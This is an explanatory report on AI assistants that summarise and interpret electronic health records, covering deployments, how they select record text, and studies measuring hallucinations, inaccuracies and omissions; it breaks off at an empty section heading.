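# AI assistants that read medical records and trial data: errors, human review and responsibility

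## What record-reading assistants do and how widely they are used

A record-reading assistant is software that searches, summarises or interprets a patient's medical record for a doctor, nurse or other professional. It runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and vendors often call it a copilot. Hospitals began connecting such models to their records in 2023, and by late 2026 the largest maker of record systems, several university hospitals and OpenAI all offered a version. The usual safeguard is for a clinician to check the output before acting on it.

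### The record and why it takes so long to read

An electronic health record is the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, medicines, orders and letters. Some of it is structured data, entered in fixed fields, such as a potassium level or a medicine order. The rest is free text, such as progress notes, radiology reports, discharge summaries and specialists' letters. Almost every US hospital now uses electronic health records. *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024*, a brief from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), describes adoption as ubiquitous and is the office's last formal count.

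A patient with several chronic illnesses may see a dozen departments over ten years, and every visit adds notes. Medical record software also lets clinicians copy yesterday's note into today's and edit it, so the same paragraph can recur many times, sometimes long after it stopped being true, and the one new sentence may be in the middle of copied text. Documents from other hospitals arrive through exchange networks or as scanned pages, and often appear in a different layout and a different part of the screen.

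Stanford's hospitals built their own assistant, ChatEHR, which often handles large volumes of text. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report that about 65% of queries involved more than 120,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model splits text. That is equivalent to about 90,000 words of plain English, the length of a novel, although formatting probably takes up part of the count. More than half of the sessions drew on records from outside Stanford. One user in the pilot described a lymph node biopsy that almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to classify. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, which led the pathologists to a definitive answer. This single testimonial illustrates clinicians' hope that these tools will find decisive documents already in the file.

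### From question to answer

Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text. To answer a request, the model calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The only information it has about a patient is the text in its context window, which limits how much it can process at once. It will produce a fluent answer even when that text doesn't support one.

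To use ChatEHR, a clinician opens a tab inside the patient's chart and selects the types of data to load and a time range. The software fetches the data, mostly in a standard exchange format called FHIR, counts the tokens and chooses a model with a large enough context window. If the record is too long for the window, the software splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. The model receives the data, a standing instruction written by the hospital and the clinician's question. The answer appears in a chat window, usually within 20 seconds. Large records can take up to 50 seconds, most of which is spent assembling the record. Stanford's training video stresses that users must verify the output before they base a decision on it.

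Other systems work the same way and differ mainly in how they select the text. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early Epic tool at UC San Diego Health that worked only on certain kinds of notes, which the user could pick from a list. The tool sent the notes to the model with one fixed instruction and could handle at most 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Many newer systems use retrieval, a search step that picks out passages of the record that seem relevant to the question and gives the model only those.

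### Four kinds of output

Ruth Adler, an invented patient, is 71 and has heart failure and type 2 diabetes. An assistant could do four things with her record, listed here from least to most risky.

**Finding a fact.** A cardiologist asks for a patient's latest heart ultrasound. The assistant replies, "12 March 2026, ejection fraction 40%" (the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat). The cardiologist can check this by opening one report. Shah and colleagues classed 27.6% of ChatEHR queries as this sort of record review and give the example of a user asking about recent chemotherapy.

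Doctors use these assistants to summarise records. Before a visit, a cardiologist asks for a summary of the past year and gets: "Admitted in June with fluid overload. Furosemide doubled to 80 mg a day. Weight stable since." The doctor can trace each sentence to its source, but someone has to read the whole year's records to find out whether the summary left anything out, such as an allergic reaction to an antibiotic in April. Summaries were the most common request at Stanford, at 30.3% of queries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers a Dutch academic hospital where a tool inside the record generates discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves.

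Some assistants extract data from medical records into fixed fields. A heart-failure registry, a database that follows patients with that condition, needs standard entries for Mrs Adler, such as "Ejection fraction: 40. Diabetes: yes. Smoking: former." Each value is easy to check when it is entered, but the people who later analyse it alongside thousands of others seldom go back to the notes. Fairview Health Services, a Minnesota health system, chose software from Layer Health to do this work for its stroke, cancer and cardiology registries, according to *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* (Pennic, 2026). The reported time saving of more than 70% is the vendor's figure.

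An assistant is **interpreting** the record when it suggests a diagnosis, a risk or an action: "Creatinine has risen from 1.1 to 1.7 mg/dL since the furosemide dose doubled. Consider a lower dose." Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function. A reader can check both values in the chart, but judging the advice takes clinical knowledge because the chart doesn't contain it. Following the advice also changes the patient's treatment. ChatEHR already does some of this work when it flags inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluates a tool used in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, which gives advice on diagnosis and treatment inside the record.

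The order is rough. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy before surgery can do more harm than a poor suggestion that the doctor ignores. The boundaries aren't firm either. For example, a summary that reads "kidney function worsening on furosemide" already implies a cause.

Four terms describe what can go wrong. A hallucination is a statement in the output that has no support in the source record, such as a pacemaker that no note mentions. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record, such as an ejection fraction of 60% where the report gives 40%. Researchers often count these two together as unsupported claims. An omission is something in the record that matters for the task but is missing from the output, such as Mrs Adler's allergic reaction. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the output leaves out.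 The first three are judged against the record, so a summary that repeats a wrong diagnosis from an old note counts as correct.

### Who offers these tools

The most widespread assistants come with the record system. Epic holds 43.7% of the market for record systems in acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Its assistant for clinicians is called Art. Epic said in March 2026 that over 85% of its customers use some form of its AI, and told customers in August that more than 300 healthcare organisations use Art's summaries. These are the company's own figures, and they count organisations regardless of how many clinicians in each use the tools. Epic also cites a survey in which 68% of users said that summaries drawing on other organisations' notes had highlighted information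 they would not otherwise have found. Its rival Oracle, which bought the record maker Cerner in 2022, also builds an assistant into its record system.

Epic is moving from summarizing records towards interpreting them and acting on them. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's new outpatient tool pulls insights from the record for the office visit, and that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with it. Epic plans a March 2027 release of Curiosity, a model trained on patient records to forecast outcomes such as readmission and stroke. In October 2026 it launched Connectors, which lets its AI agents fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications, according to *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026). An agent that misreads a record could then take a wrong action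 in one of those applications.

Some hospitals have built their own record-reading assistants. Stanford started with a secure chat site separate from the record, but its use was limited because users had to copy and paste chart text into it. ChatEHR removed that step. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, and in roughly three months 1,075 people completed the training and users ran 23,000 sessions. About 100 people used it on a given day, a small fraction of those with access. Stanford also runs seven automations, which perform fixed tasks without a clinician having to ask a question. One looks for patients who could move to a less intensive unit, which spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day.

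*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a system that the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs on its own server. The hospital wanted more freedom to customise and validate its tools than vendors' services allow, so it bought a server with eight high-end Nvidia processors and keeps patient data on its own network. The server runs Qwen3-235B, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A web application inside Epic sends the clinician's question to the model, which also receives material retrieved from the patient's structured data, hospital and regional documents, and medical literature.

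Saint-Luc first tried the assistant for a month with 28 physicians in nine specialties, 64% of whom used it daily. They held 482 conversations with it, and over 70% of the interactions were for summarising, looking things up or drafting notes. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. That is about three conversations per user per month, far fewer than in the pilot, so use in the pilot was a poor guide to ordinary use. The hospital chose not to measure time savings or effects on patients, because a first deployment without a control group could not have shown either.

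A smaller project at the University of Pennsylvania also searches images and scanned documents, and its answers link to their sources. The university's *Chart Hero* reports that, as of January 2026, the project had over 50 test users and had produced more than 1,000 outputs in its first three months.

General AI companies now offer record-reading assistants too. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace for hospitals, in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the link to Epic on 1 September. A clinician can ask what has changed since the last visit and receive a summary that points back to the chart. UCSF Health is a pilot partner. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT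 and Codex* states that the connection is read-only, that it cannot place orders or open a chart the user has no permission to see, and that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing the underlying record. Epic said that OpenAI had used freely available FHIR interfaces, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). If so, other AI companies can build similar links.

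### How much hospitals and clinicians use them

The best national figures cover the United States. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025 and weighted to represent the country. They found that 77% used generative AI, which produces text or other content. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) reported a figure of 31.5% for the previous year. Comparing the two figures overstates the growth somewhat, because the 31.5% covers only AI integrated with the electronic health record, while the 77% also includes other tools. In 2025, 61% of hospitals had integrated tools, nearly double the previous year's share.

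Much of this use is for writing notes. 73% of hospitals used ambient scribes, which draft a note from a recorded conversation between clinician and patient. Separate questions about each use show that reading the record is less common. The physician figures below come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

| Use of AI | Who reported it | Share | When | Source |
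|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the chart for nursing handoff | US hospitals | 33% | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| Summarising the chart when a patient arrives from another care setting | US hospitals | 26% | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| Generating discharge summaries for patients | US hospitals | 34% | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| Clinical decision support, generative or predictive | US hospitals | 54% | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
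| Chart summaries | US physicians | 28% (12% in 2024) | January–February 2026 | American Medical Association |
| Assistive diagnosis | US physicians | 17% (12% in 2024) | January–February 2026 | American Medical Association |

A hospital's "yes" may cover one ward or all of them, and the decision-support figure includes older statistical tools that involve no language model. The physicians' answers better reflect actual use, but the survey's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who merely know of AI in their practice; 72% use at least one application. All these figures predate OpenAI's link to Epic and most of Epic's 2026 releases, so use by the end of 2026 is probably higher.

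At 12 organisations that use Epic, 30% of nurses used AI to summarise a shift or a patient's stay, according to a survey by the research firm KLAS, reported in *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026). In the same survey, fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who had taken up AI tools agreed that they had been adequately trained to handle AI-generated content.

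## Choosing which parts of the record the model reads

An assistant's software selects the text the model receives. If it leaves out a biopsy report, even a good model will leave the biopsy out of its summary, so many errors arise before the model starts writing. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the retrieved documents supported 96 answers about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Among the answers with no support at all, 83% failed because the search hadn't returned the relevant document.

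Developers use three basic methods and often combine them. The software can give the model a fixed selection of recent notes, relevant passages found by searching the record, or the whole record.

### A fixed selection of recent notes

In this approach, the software follows a rule that someone set in advance. It takes notes of certain types, such as discharge summaries and clinic notes, starting with the newest and stopping at a token limit. The model gets the same material whatever the question.

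Giving the model only the most recent notes is fast and takes little computing, and the clinician can know exactly what the model read. Recent notes also tend to restate the main points of the history. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with others on US hospital stays of a week or more. For listing the main diagnoses, a few thousand tokens of recent notes generally worked slightly better than the same amount of text found by search, and much longer inputs added little.

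Giving a model only the latest notes fails for facts that doctors write down once. In the same study, the models also had to list every scan from the stay. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22 out of 100 when it read the latest 8,000 tokens of notes, on a measure that combines the share of actual scans it listed with the share of its listed scans that were real. It scored 73 when it read a similar amount of text found by search.

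The age of the evidence also affects accuracy. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) asked four small models 1,000 questions about synthetic patient histories. Given only recent material, Qwen3-8B answered 84% of questions correctly when the evidence was in the last few sessions and 36% when it was more than 20 sessions back. Accuracy on questions with the oldest evidence rose to 61% with a search that combined passages with extracted facts.

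UC San Diego Health tested a tool of this type before launch. As *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes, ten physicians, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, tried Epic's early summary tool, with its 8,192-token limit, on recent patients' records in August and September 2024. The physicians rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively, and wrote free-text comments on 147. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme:

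| Theme of the comment | Count |
|---|---|
| Positive, accurate or relevant | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, such as the token limit | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Hallucination or wrong information | 5 |
| Slow to generate | 3 |

One physician complained that the limit had restricted the summary to two notes. Other omissions arose after the notes had been selected. One summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes the tool had summarised mentioned it.

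One of the five comments on wrong information concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. It was recorded as severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary, an error that could lead a doctor to treat it less urgently.

These figures count comments from ten people, so they can't give an error rate. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, so the 46 may be an undercount. The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about a year and a half old at the time of the test. Newer models accept far more text, so the complaints about the token limit are out of date.

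Omissions are still a prominent problem with newer models. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine of these models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. The questions came from the real, de-identified records of 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. The best combination of model and method found 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of responses, 99.2% of the facts the models stated were true to the record.

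### Retrieval by search

A search lets the assistant reach old documents without loading everything in between. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, built a typical pipeline, which works like this:

1. The software cuts every note into chunks of 512 tokens, somewhat under 400 words.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
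3. When a question arrives, the software ranks the chunks twice, once by closeness of meaning and once by shared words. The meaning search can connect "water tablet" with furosemide, while the word search is good at rare names.
4. It merges the two rankings. Each chunk scores 1/(k + rank) in each list, where k is a constant, and the software adds the two scores. A chunk near the top of either list does well.
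5. Another model compares the leading chunks with the question in finer detail and keeps the best.
6. The software sorts these by date and passes them to the language model with the question.

The main attraction of searching the record for relevant notes is the lower cost. For most of the models that Cahoon and colleagues tested, searching by meaning found at least as many facts as filling the context window with the newest notes, and it used 69% fewer tokens on average. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models in the test, retrieving at most 50 documents would cut the cost of the whole benchmark by 86%, a saving of about $1.65 a question. Searching by shared words alone gave uneven results.

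A search finds text that resembles the question, so it may miss a relevant passage that does not. Myers and colleagues asked models to reconstruct which antibiotics a patient had received and when. When the search retrieved 20 chunks of 128 tokens each, it missed useful information for 32% of the drugs. A request such as "summarise this patient" is harder still, because it gives the search almost nothing to match.

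Models also do worse on questions about change over time when they read only selected parts of the record. AlMannaa and colleagues' pipeline did better overall than loading all the notes, but worse on reasoning across a patient's history. Favouring recent chunks can make this worse. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach on the records of pregnant patients at a Chinese hospital. It helped with questions that a single finding could settle, but accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.5% on questions with evidence spread across the pregnancy.

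One remedy is to let the model search repeatedly. This kind of system, usually called an agent, reads the first results, decides what is missing and searches again. In the myeloma study, an agent agreed with the experts on 79.6% of questions, compared with 75.4% for a more conventional multi-round search and 75.8% for loading the documents directly. On the pregnancy records, an agent gained 4.6 percentage points over direct loading, though it used more tokens than the full history contained. At Stanford, however, agents found no more facts than a single search by meaning, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse as an agent than when given only recent notes.

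The difference may come from how much guidance the agent gets. Moll and colleagues wrote a library of instructions for particular kinds of myeloma question, and removing it lowered the agent's score by 3.0 points, which was most of its advantage. A hospital that buys a general-purpose agent shouldn't count on the same gain.

### Loading the whole record

The third method gives the model the whole record, so no search can miss anything. Stanford's ChatEHR comes close to this within the time range and data types that the user selects. A third of sessions include every available data type, such as notes, laboratory results and records from other institutions.

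According to Shah and colleagues, a full record can reach 20 million tokens. ChatEHR has to split such a record into parts. If one part shows when a drug was started and another describes a rash two weeks later, no single run of the model includes both facts, and the link may be lost when the software combines the answers.

A user who chooses "the last 12 months" also makes the selection fixed again. ChatEHR's standing instruction allows for this by requiring the model to answer only from the supplied data and, if the answer isn't there, to explain that it may lie outside the chosen period.

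Loading so much text costs an average of $0.16 per query, which is affordable at Stanford's scale. Most of the delay (more than 95% for complex records) comes from assembling the record, so a search would save little time unless the hospital had already prepared a searchable index.

Accuracy is the larger concern. Language models often use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at its beginning or end. Xiang and colleagues measured the combined effect of length and clutter by asking 17 models the same 1,500 multiple-choice questions under different conditions. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model when given only the relevant facts, answered 79.1% correctly in that condition and 68.7% when given the patient's whole history up to that point. Every model lost accuracy, by between 7.6 and 22.7 percentage points. The histories averaged only about 31,000 tokens, and most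 ChatEHR queries exceed roughly four times that length.

Accuracy fell further as records grew. In the myeloma study, agreement with the experts was 19.6 points lower for the longest records than for the shortest when the software loaded the documents directly, 26.5 points lower with a single search and 7.1 points lower with the agent. The longest group had only ten patients, and long records usually belong to people with complicated illnesses, so length may not be the whole cause. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports only small declines for some models on records of up to 27,000 tokens, but sharp declines for models built for 8,192 tokens.

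A long input can also make a model more likely to give an answer when the record doesn't contain one. Akinrele and colleagues included questions with a false premise, which a model should reject. The four small models rejected an average of 15% of these questions when given the full history, and 34% when given facts found by search. An instruction like ChatEHR's may therefore not be enough by itself, although larger models may follow it better.

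By contrast, *ClinTraceBench* (2026), which covers 6,271 questions and four models, found that loading the whole record gave the best accuracy overall, though not on every type of task. It also found that search by meaning was nearly as accurate at lower cost. The table shows the direct comparisons from the other studies.

| Task and measure | Recent notes | Search | Whole record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
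| Listing scans from a hospital stay, o4-mini, score out of 100 | 22 | 73 | 77 (up to 128,000 tokens) | Myers and colleagues |
| Questions on myeloma records, agreement with experts | – | 72% (single), 75% (multi-round) | 76% | Moll and colleagues |
| Multiple-choice questions on pregnancy records, average of three models | 55% (same-day records) | 59% | 60% | Xiang and colleagues |
| Answerable questions on synthetic histories, average of three models | 40% | 62% | 57% | Akinrele and colleagues |

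The last row leaves out a fourth model, Mistral-7B, which gave a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions when it received the full history. Some histories were also too long for another model's context window, so the "whole" history it received was sometimes incomplete.

Search and whole-record loading perform similarly, and both beat a short selection of recent notes when the answer may be in older ones. For a short record, loading everything is simpler. For a very long one, search costs less and is nearly as accurate on factual questions. Most of these tests used small or older models, partly because hospitals can run them on their own computers, so the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less accuracy on long inputs. A hospital can check this by testing its assistant on its own longest records.

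### A drug allergy in an old scanned letter

Suppose Ruth Adler, the invented heart-failure patient, once collapsed after a penicillin injection. The only mention of it is in a 2009 letter from another hospital, which a clerk scanned into her record. Her allergy list shows just the sulfa antibiotic that caused her reaction in April. She now has pneumonia, and a doctor asks the assistant whether she has any drug allergies.

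A scan is an image, so no method will help unless software has converted it to text or the model can read images. Stanford's users began to expect scanned documents as soon as ChatEHR included outside records. Models can read pages as images, but less reliably. When Xiang and colleagues supplied the pregnancy records as page images instead of text, average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 52.7%. We assume here that the conversion to text worked.

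**A fixed selection** leaves out the letter because it is too old and probably the wrong type. The assistant replies, "Sulfa antibiotic, April 2026." This answer matches everything the model received and looks complete. The doctor might then prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

**With retrieval**, whether the letter reaches the model depends on its wording. "Allergic to penicillin" would probably rank high. "She lost consciousness shortly after the injection" shares no important word with the question, and dozens of later notes that repeat "Allergies: sulfa" could fill all the available places. A further search for "penicillin reaction" would improve the odds, but the software would have to generate that search or the doctor would have to think of it.

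**With the whole record**, the model receives the letter if the doctor chose the full time range and included outside documents. It must then find one sentence among hundreds of thousands of tokens, while every later note mentions only sulfa. If the software has split the record, only one part's answer will include penicillin, and the step that combines the answers has to keep it.

Correcting the record is a more dependable fix. Once someone finds the letter and adds penicillin to the allergy list, the software can load that list with every question, however it selects the rest of the record.

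### Errors already in the record

Even when the model is given the right parts of the record, those parts may contain errors. Telling the model to rely only on the record helps prevent hallucination, but it also encourages the model to repeat those errors.

Copied text is the most familiar problem. Suppose a note from May gives Mrs Adler's furosemide dose as 40 mg, and doctors copy the paragraph into six later notes after the dose has risen to 80 mg. A fixed selection treats the copies as new because the notes have new dates. A search may return six chunks with the old dose and one with the current dose. In their benchmark, Cahoon and colleagues kept only the latest mention of each fact. This removes repetition, but the latest mention can itself be an outdated copy.

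Problem lists, which record a patient's diagnoses, go out of date when nobody removes conditions that have resolved. A model may then present an old pneumonia as current. Entries can also conflict. In the San Diego case, the cardiology note that listed the aortic stenosis as severe also included a review of earlier heart ultrasounds. The word "moderate" may have come from one of those, although the study didn't trace the cause. Such conflicts are easier to spot when the assistant shows the date and source of each statement.

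Sometimes the information is missing from the record. For 22.4% of the antibiotics that Myers and colleagues analysed, the notes didn't give enough detail to name the drug and date its use, most often because the patient had come from another hospital. Someone can also deliberately mislead a model by planting instructions for it in a record.

Ambient scribes add a newer source of error. Lee, an emergency physician, describes a risk he calls "laundered history" in *AI in Clinical Practice*, his slides for a US National Academies workshop in April 2026. A scribe makes a mistake, a hurried doctor signs the note, and the mistake appears in the next AI summary as confirmed history.

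At the same workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at UCSF, gave a real example of the first step. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." An assistant that later read this note could list the drug as a current treatment.

The evidence that such errors spread is thin. Lee's slides give no figures for it, and Yazdany's example doesn't follow the error into a later summary. Spread is plausible, though, because an assistant can't tell from a signed note alone that its content is wrong. Structured data offers a partial check. If the doctor had cancelled the tacrolimus order, an assistant that read both the orders and the notes could point out the contradiction. The San Diego tool couldn't do this because it read only notes.

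## Counting the errors in an output

Two teams can examine the same summary and report very different error rates, because the rate depends on how they count. Most published methods follow some version of this procedure:

1. Define the types of error and the grades of severity before reading any outputs.
2. Split each output into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can mark true or false on their own.
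3. Check each claim against the record.
4. Search the record separately for omissions, since checking what an output states can't reveal what it leaves out.
5. Have clinicians settle the doubtful cases and recheck a sample of the claims that passed.

### Types of error and severity

Researchers use the same words for different errors. Shah and colleagues separate hallucinations from inaccuracies when they evaluate ChatEHR. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) call both hallucinations and divide them into fabrications, negations that reverse a fact, unsupported causes, and contextual errors that mix unrelated topics. Their hallucination rate is therefore closer to a rate of unsupported claims.

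Other schemes sort errors by subject. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) uses seven types for discharge summaries: diagnoses, medicines, test results, times, numerical values, negations and invented facts. A hospital that finds most of its errors among medicines can direct its checks there.

The definitions also have to cover statements inferred from the record. Suppose a summary lists diabetes, and the record shows long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, but no diagnosis. Ye and colleagues grade this as weak support, between explicit support and none, and reserve their most serious grade for contradictions. A team that uses only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" has to decide in advance which one applies to such a statement.

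Severity also needs a written rule. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Shah and colleagues use five levels, from no harm to death, and have a language model assign them. In Ruth Adler's case, a wrong ejection fraction would probably be major, because doctors choose heart-failure drugs partly by that number. An admission date off by a day would usually be minor.

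### Checking claim by claim

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, is the simplest claim-by-claim measure. It breaks a text into atomic claims, checks each against a trusted source (here, the patient's record) and gives the percentage that the source supports.

Suppose an assistant writes about Mrs Adler: "Admitted in June with fluid overload. Furosemide doubled to 80 mg a day. Ejection fraction 60%. Has a pacemaker."

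| Atomic claim | Record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The admission was in June | June admission | Supported |
| The reason was fluid overload | Fluid overload | Supported |
| The furosemide dose doubled | Rise from 40 to 80 mg | Supported |
| The new dose is 80 mg a day | 80 mg a day | Supported |
| The ejection fraction is 60% | 40% | Inaccuracy |
| She has a pacemaker | No mention | Hallucination |

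Four of the six claims have support, so the score is 67%. A checker who treats each sentence as one claim scores the same text at two out of four, or 50%. Neither score reflects that the text omits the allergic reaction from April.

Language models usually split the outputs into claims, and their results differ widely. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems into facts. Some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. A higher count didn't mean better coverage, since the smaller open models often dropped key details or invented some. A percentage of claims can therefore be compared between two assistants only if the same model split both sets of outputs with the same instructions.

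Checking claims against a long record takes more machinery. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A language model splits the text under test into atomic claims.
2. The model also splits the notes in the patient's record into facts, which the software stores in a searchable database with their dates and sources.
3. For each claim, a search by meaning and by shared words retrieves the most relevant facts.
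4. A model judge, which is a language model used to check another model's output, compares the claim with those facts. It returns "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", with a reason.
5. The software reports the percentage of claims with each verdict.

In one example, a summary stated that a man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that he had the tube for a procedure, so the judge marked the claim "Not Supported". The summary also mentioned vomiting, which was not in the retrieved facts, so the judge marked that claim "Not Addressed". These verdicts roughly correspond to inaccuracy and hallucination, but the judge did not apply them consistently. It also returned "Not Supported" for a heart-muscle disease that the retrieved facts didn't mention.

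To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement. VeriFact matched the final labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians matched one another at most 88.5% of the time.

That comparison favours the software because the final labels came from majority votes and adjudication, which remove individual slips and so make the labels easier to match than another clinician's raw answers. Most statements were also supported by the record, and agreement on those is easy. Clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on claims in the model-written summaries that at least one of them had labelled "Not Supported". When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so 34% agreement means that a typical suspected error divided the panel. The procedure therefore needs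 adjudication, and an error rate from a single reviewer deserves caution.

Shah and colleagues adapted VeriFact for ChatEHR but stopped splitting the text into atomic claims. Instead, their software cuts each summary into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and asks a model whether the record supports every relevant fact in the piece. A second request sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies. This gives the number of errors per summary, but not the percentage of claims that are wrong, because the total number of claims was not counted.

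### Rating the whole summary

Physicians can score a summary as a whole instead of counting its errors. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a form for this, the PDSQI-9, developed by a team from the University of Wisconsin, Epic and other institutions. The rater judges whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and well synthesised, and whether it cites its sources and avoids stigmatising language. Most items use a five-point scale.

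Seven trained physicians completed 779 evaluations. Their reliability coefficient was 0.867, where 1 means perfectly consistent ratings. That figure applies to the average of several raters' scores, and a single physician's scores would be less reliable. The test also included summaries with planted errors, which are easier to tell apart from good summaries than the summaries of two competent products would be from each other.

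Rating a summary took about ten minutes, even for patients with only three to five notes. When the notes were longer, the physicians rated the summaries as less thorough and disagreed more about thoroughness.

The PDSQI-9 captures faults that claim-checking misses, such as when a summary is true but useless. It can't replace a count of errors, because a score of 4 out of 5 for accuracy doesn't show whether the fault was a misspelt clinic name or a wrong dose.

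### Why omissions are harder to count

Reviewers can check an output's claims for errors, but to find omissions they must first decide what the output should have contained. Even a good summary of a ten-year record leaves out thousands of facts, so a missing fact is not necessarily an error.

Munnangi and colleagues use a mechanical measure, fact recall, which is the share of sentences in the source that follow from the extracted facts. It suits their task of restating a whole note. But it would penalise a summary for being brief, because leaving out a parking instruction would count as much as leaving out an allergy.

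In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, by Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, senior physicians read the original discharge summaries of 30 Stanford inpatients and picked three facts per patient that any good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten language models then voted on whether each AI-written summary contained each fact.

The jury's votes agreed closely with the majority view of seven physicians. Kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was 81% for the jury and 67% for a single physician on summaries from a workflow using GPT-4o. On summaries from a second workflow, the jury scored only two percentage points higher than the physician. The jury is therefore about as good as one physician at deciding whether a known fact is present in a summary.

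The choice of facts limits what this method can find. Mrs Adler's allergic reaction would count as an omission only if a physician had chosen it as one of her three facts. If whoever wrote the original discharge summary forgot something, it is also unlikely to be chosen. MedFactEval works well for comparing versions of a tool, but it can't count all the omissions.

Models can also disagree about which facts are important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same details from consultations. Their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models, using a written grading guide, reached 0.66 on a larger set.

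The same study tested whether model judges detect missing facts. The team built 500 pairs of consultation notes that differed by one planted error and checked whether a judge rated the flawed note lower. Guessing would score 0.50. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions didn't make the judges reliable enough to use for detecting omissions.

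Listing the facts in the source, then looking for each one in the note, helped detect omissions. One such method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The second method still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission, even though it had to search only a consultation transcript. A low omission rate from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's summaries are complete.

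Human-written summaries aren't a reliable standard for counting errors either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### How the denominator changes the headline

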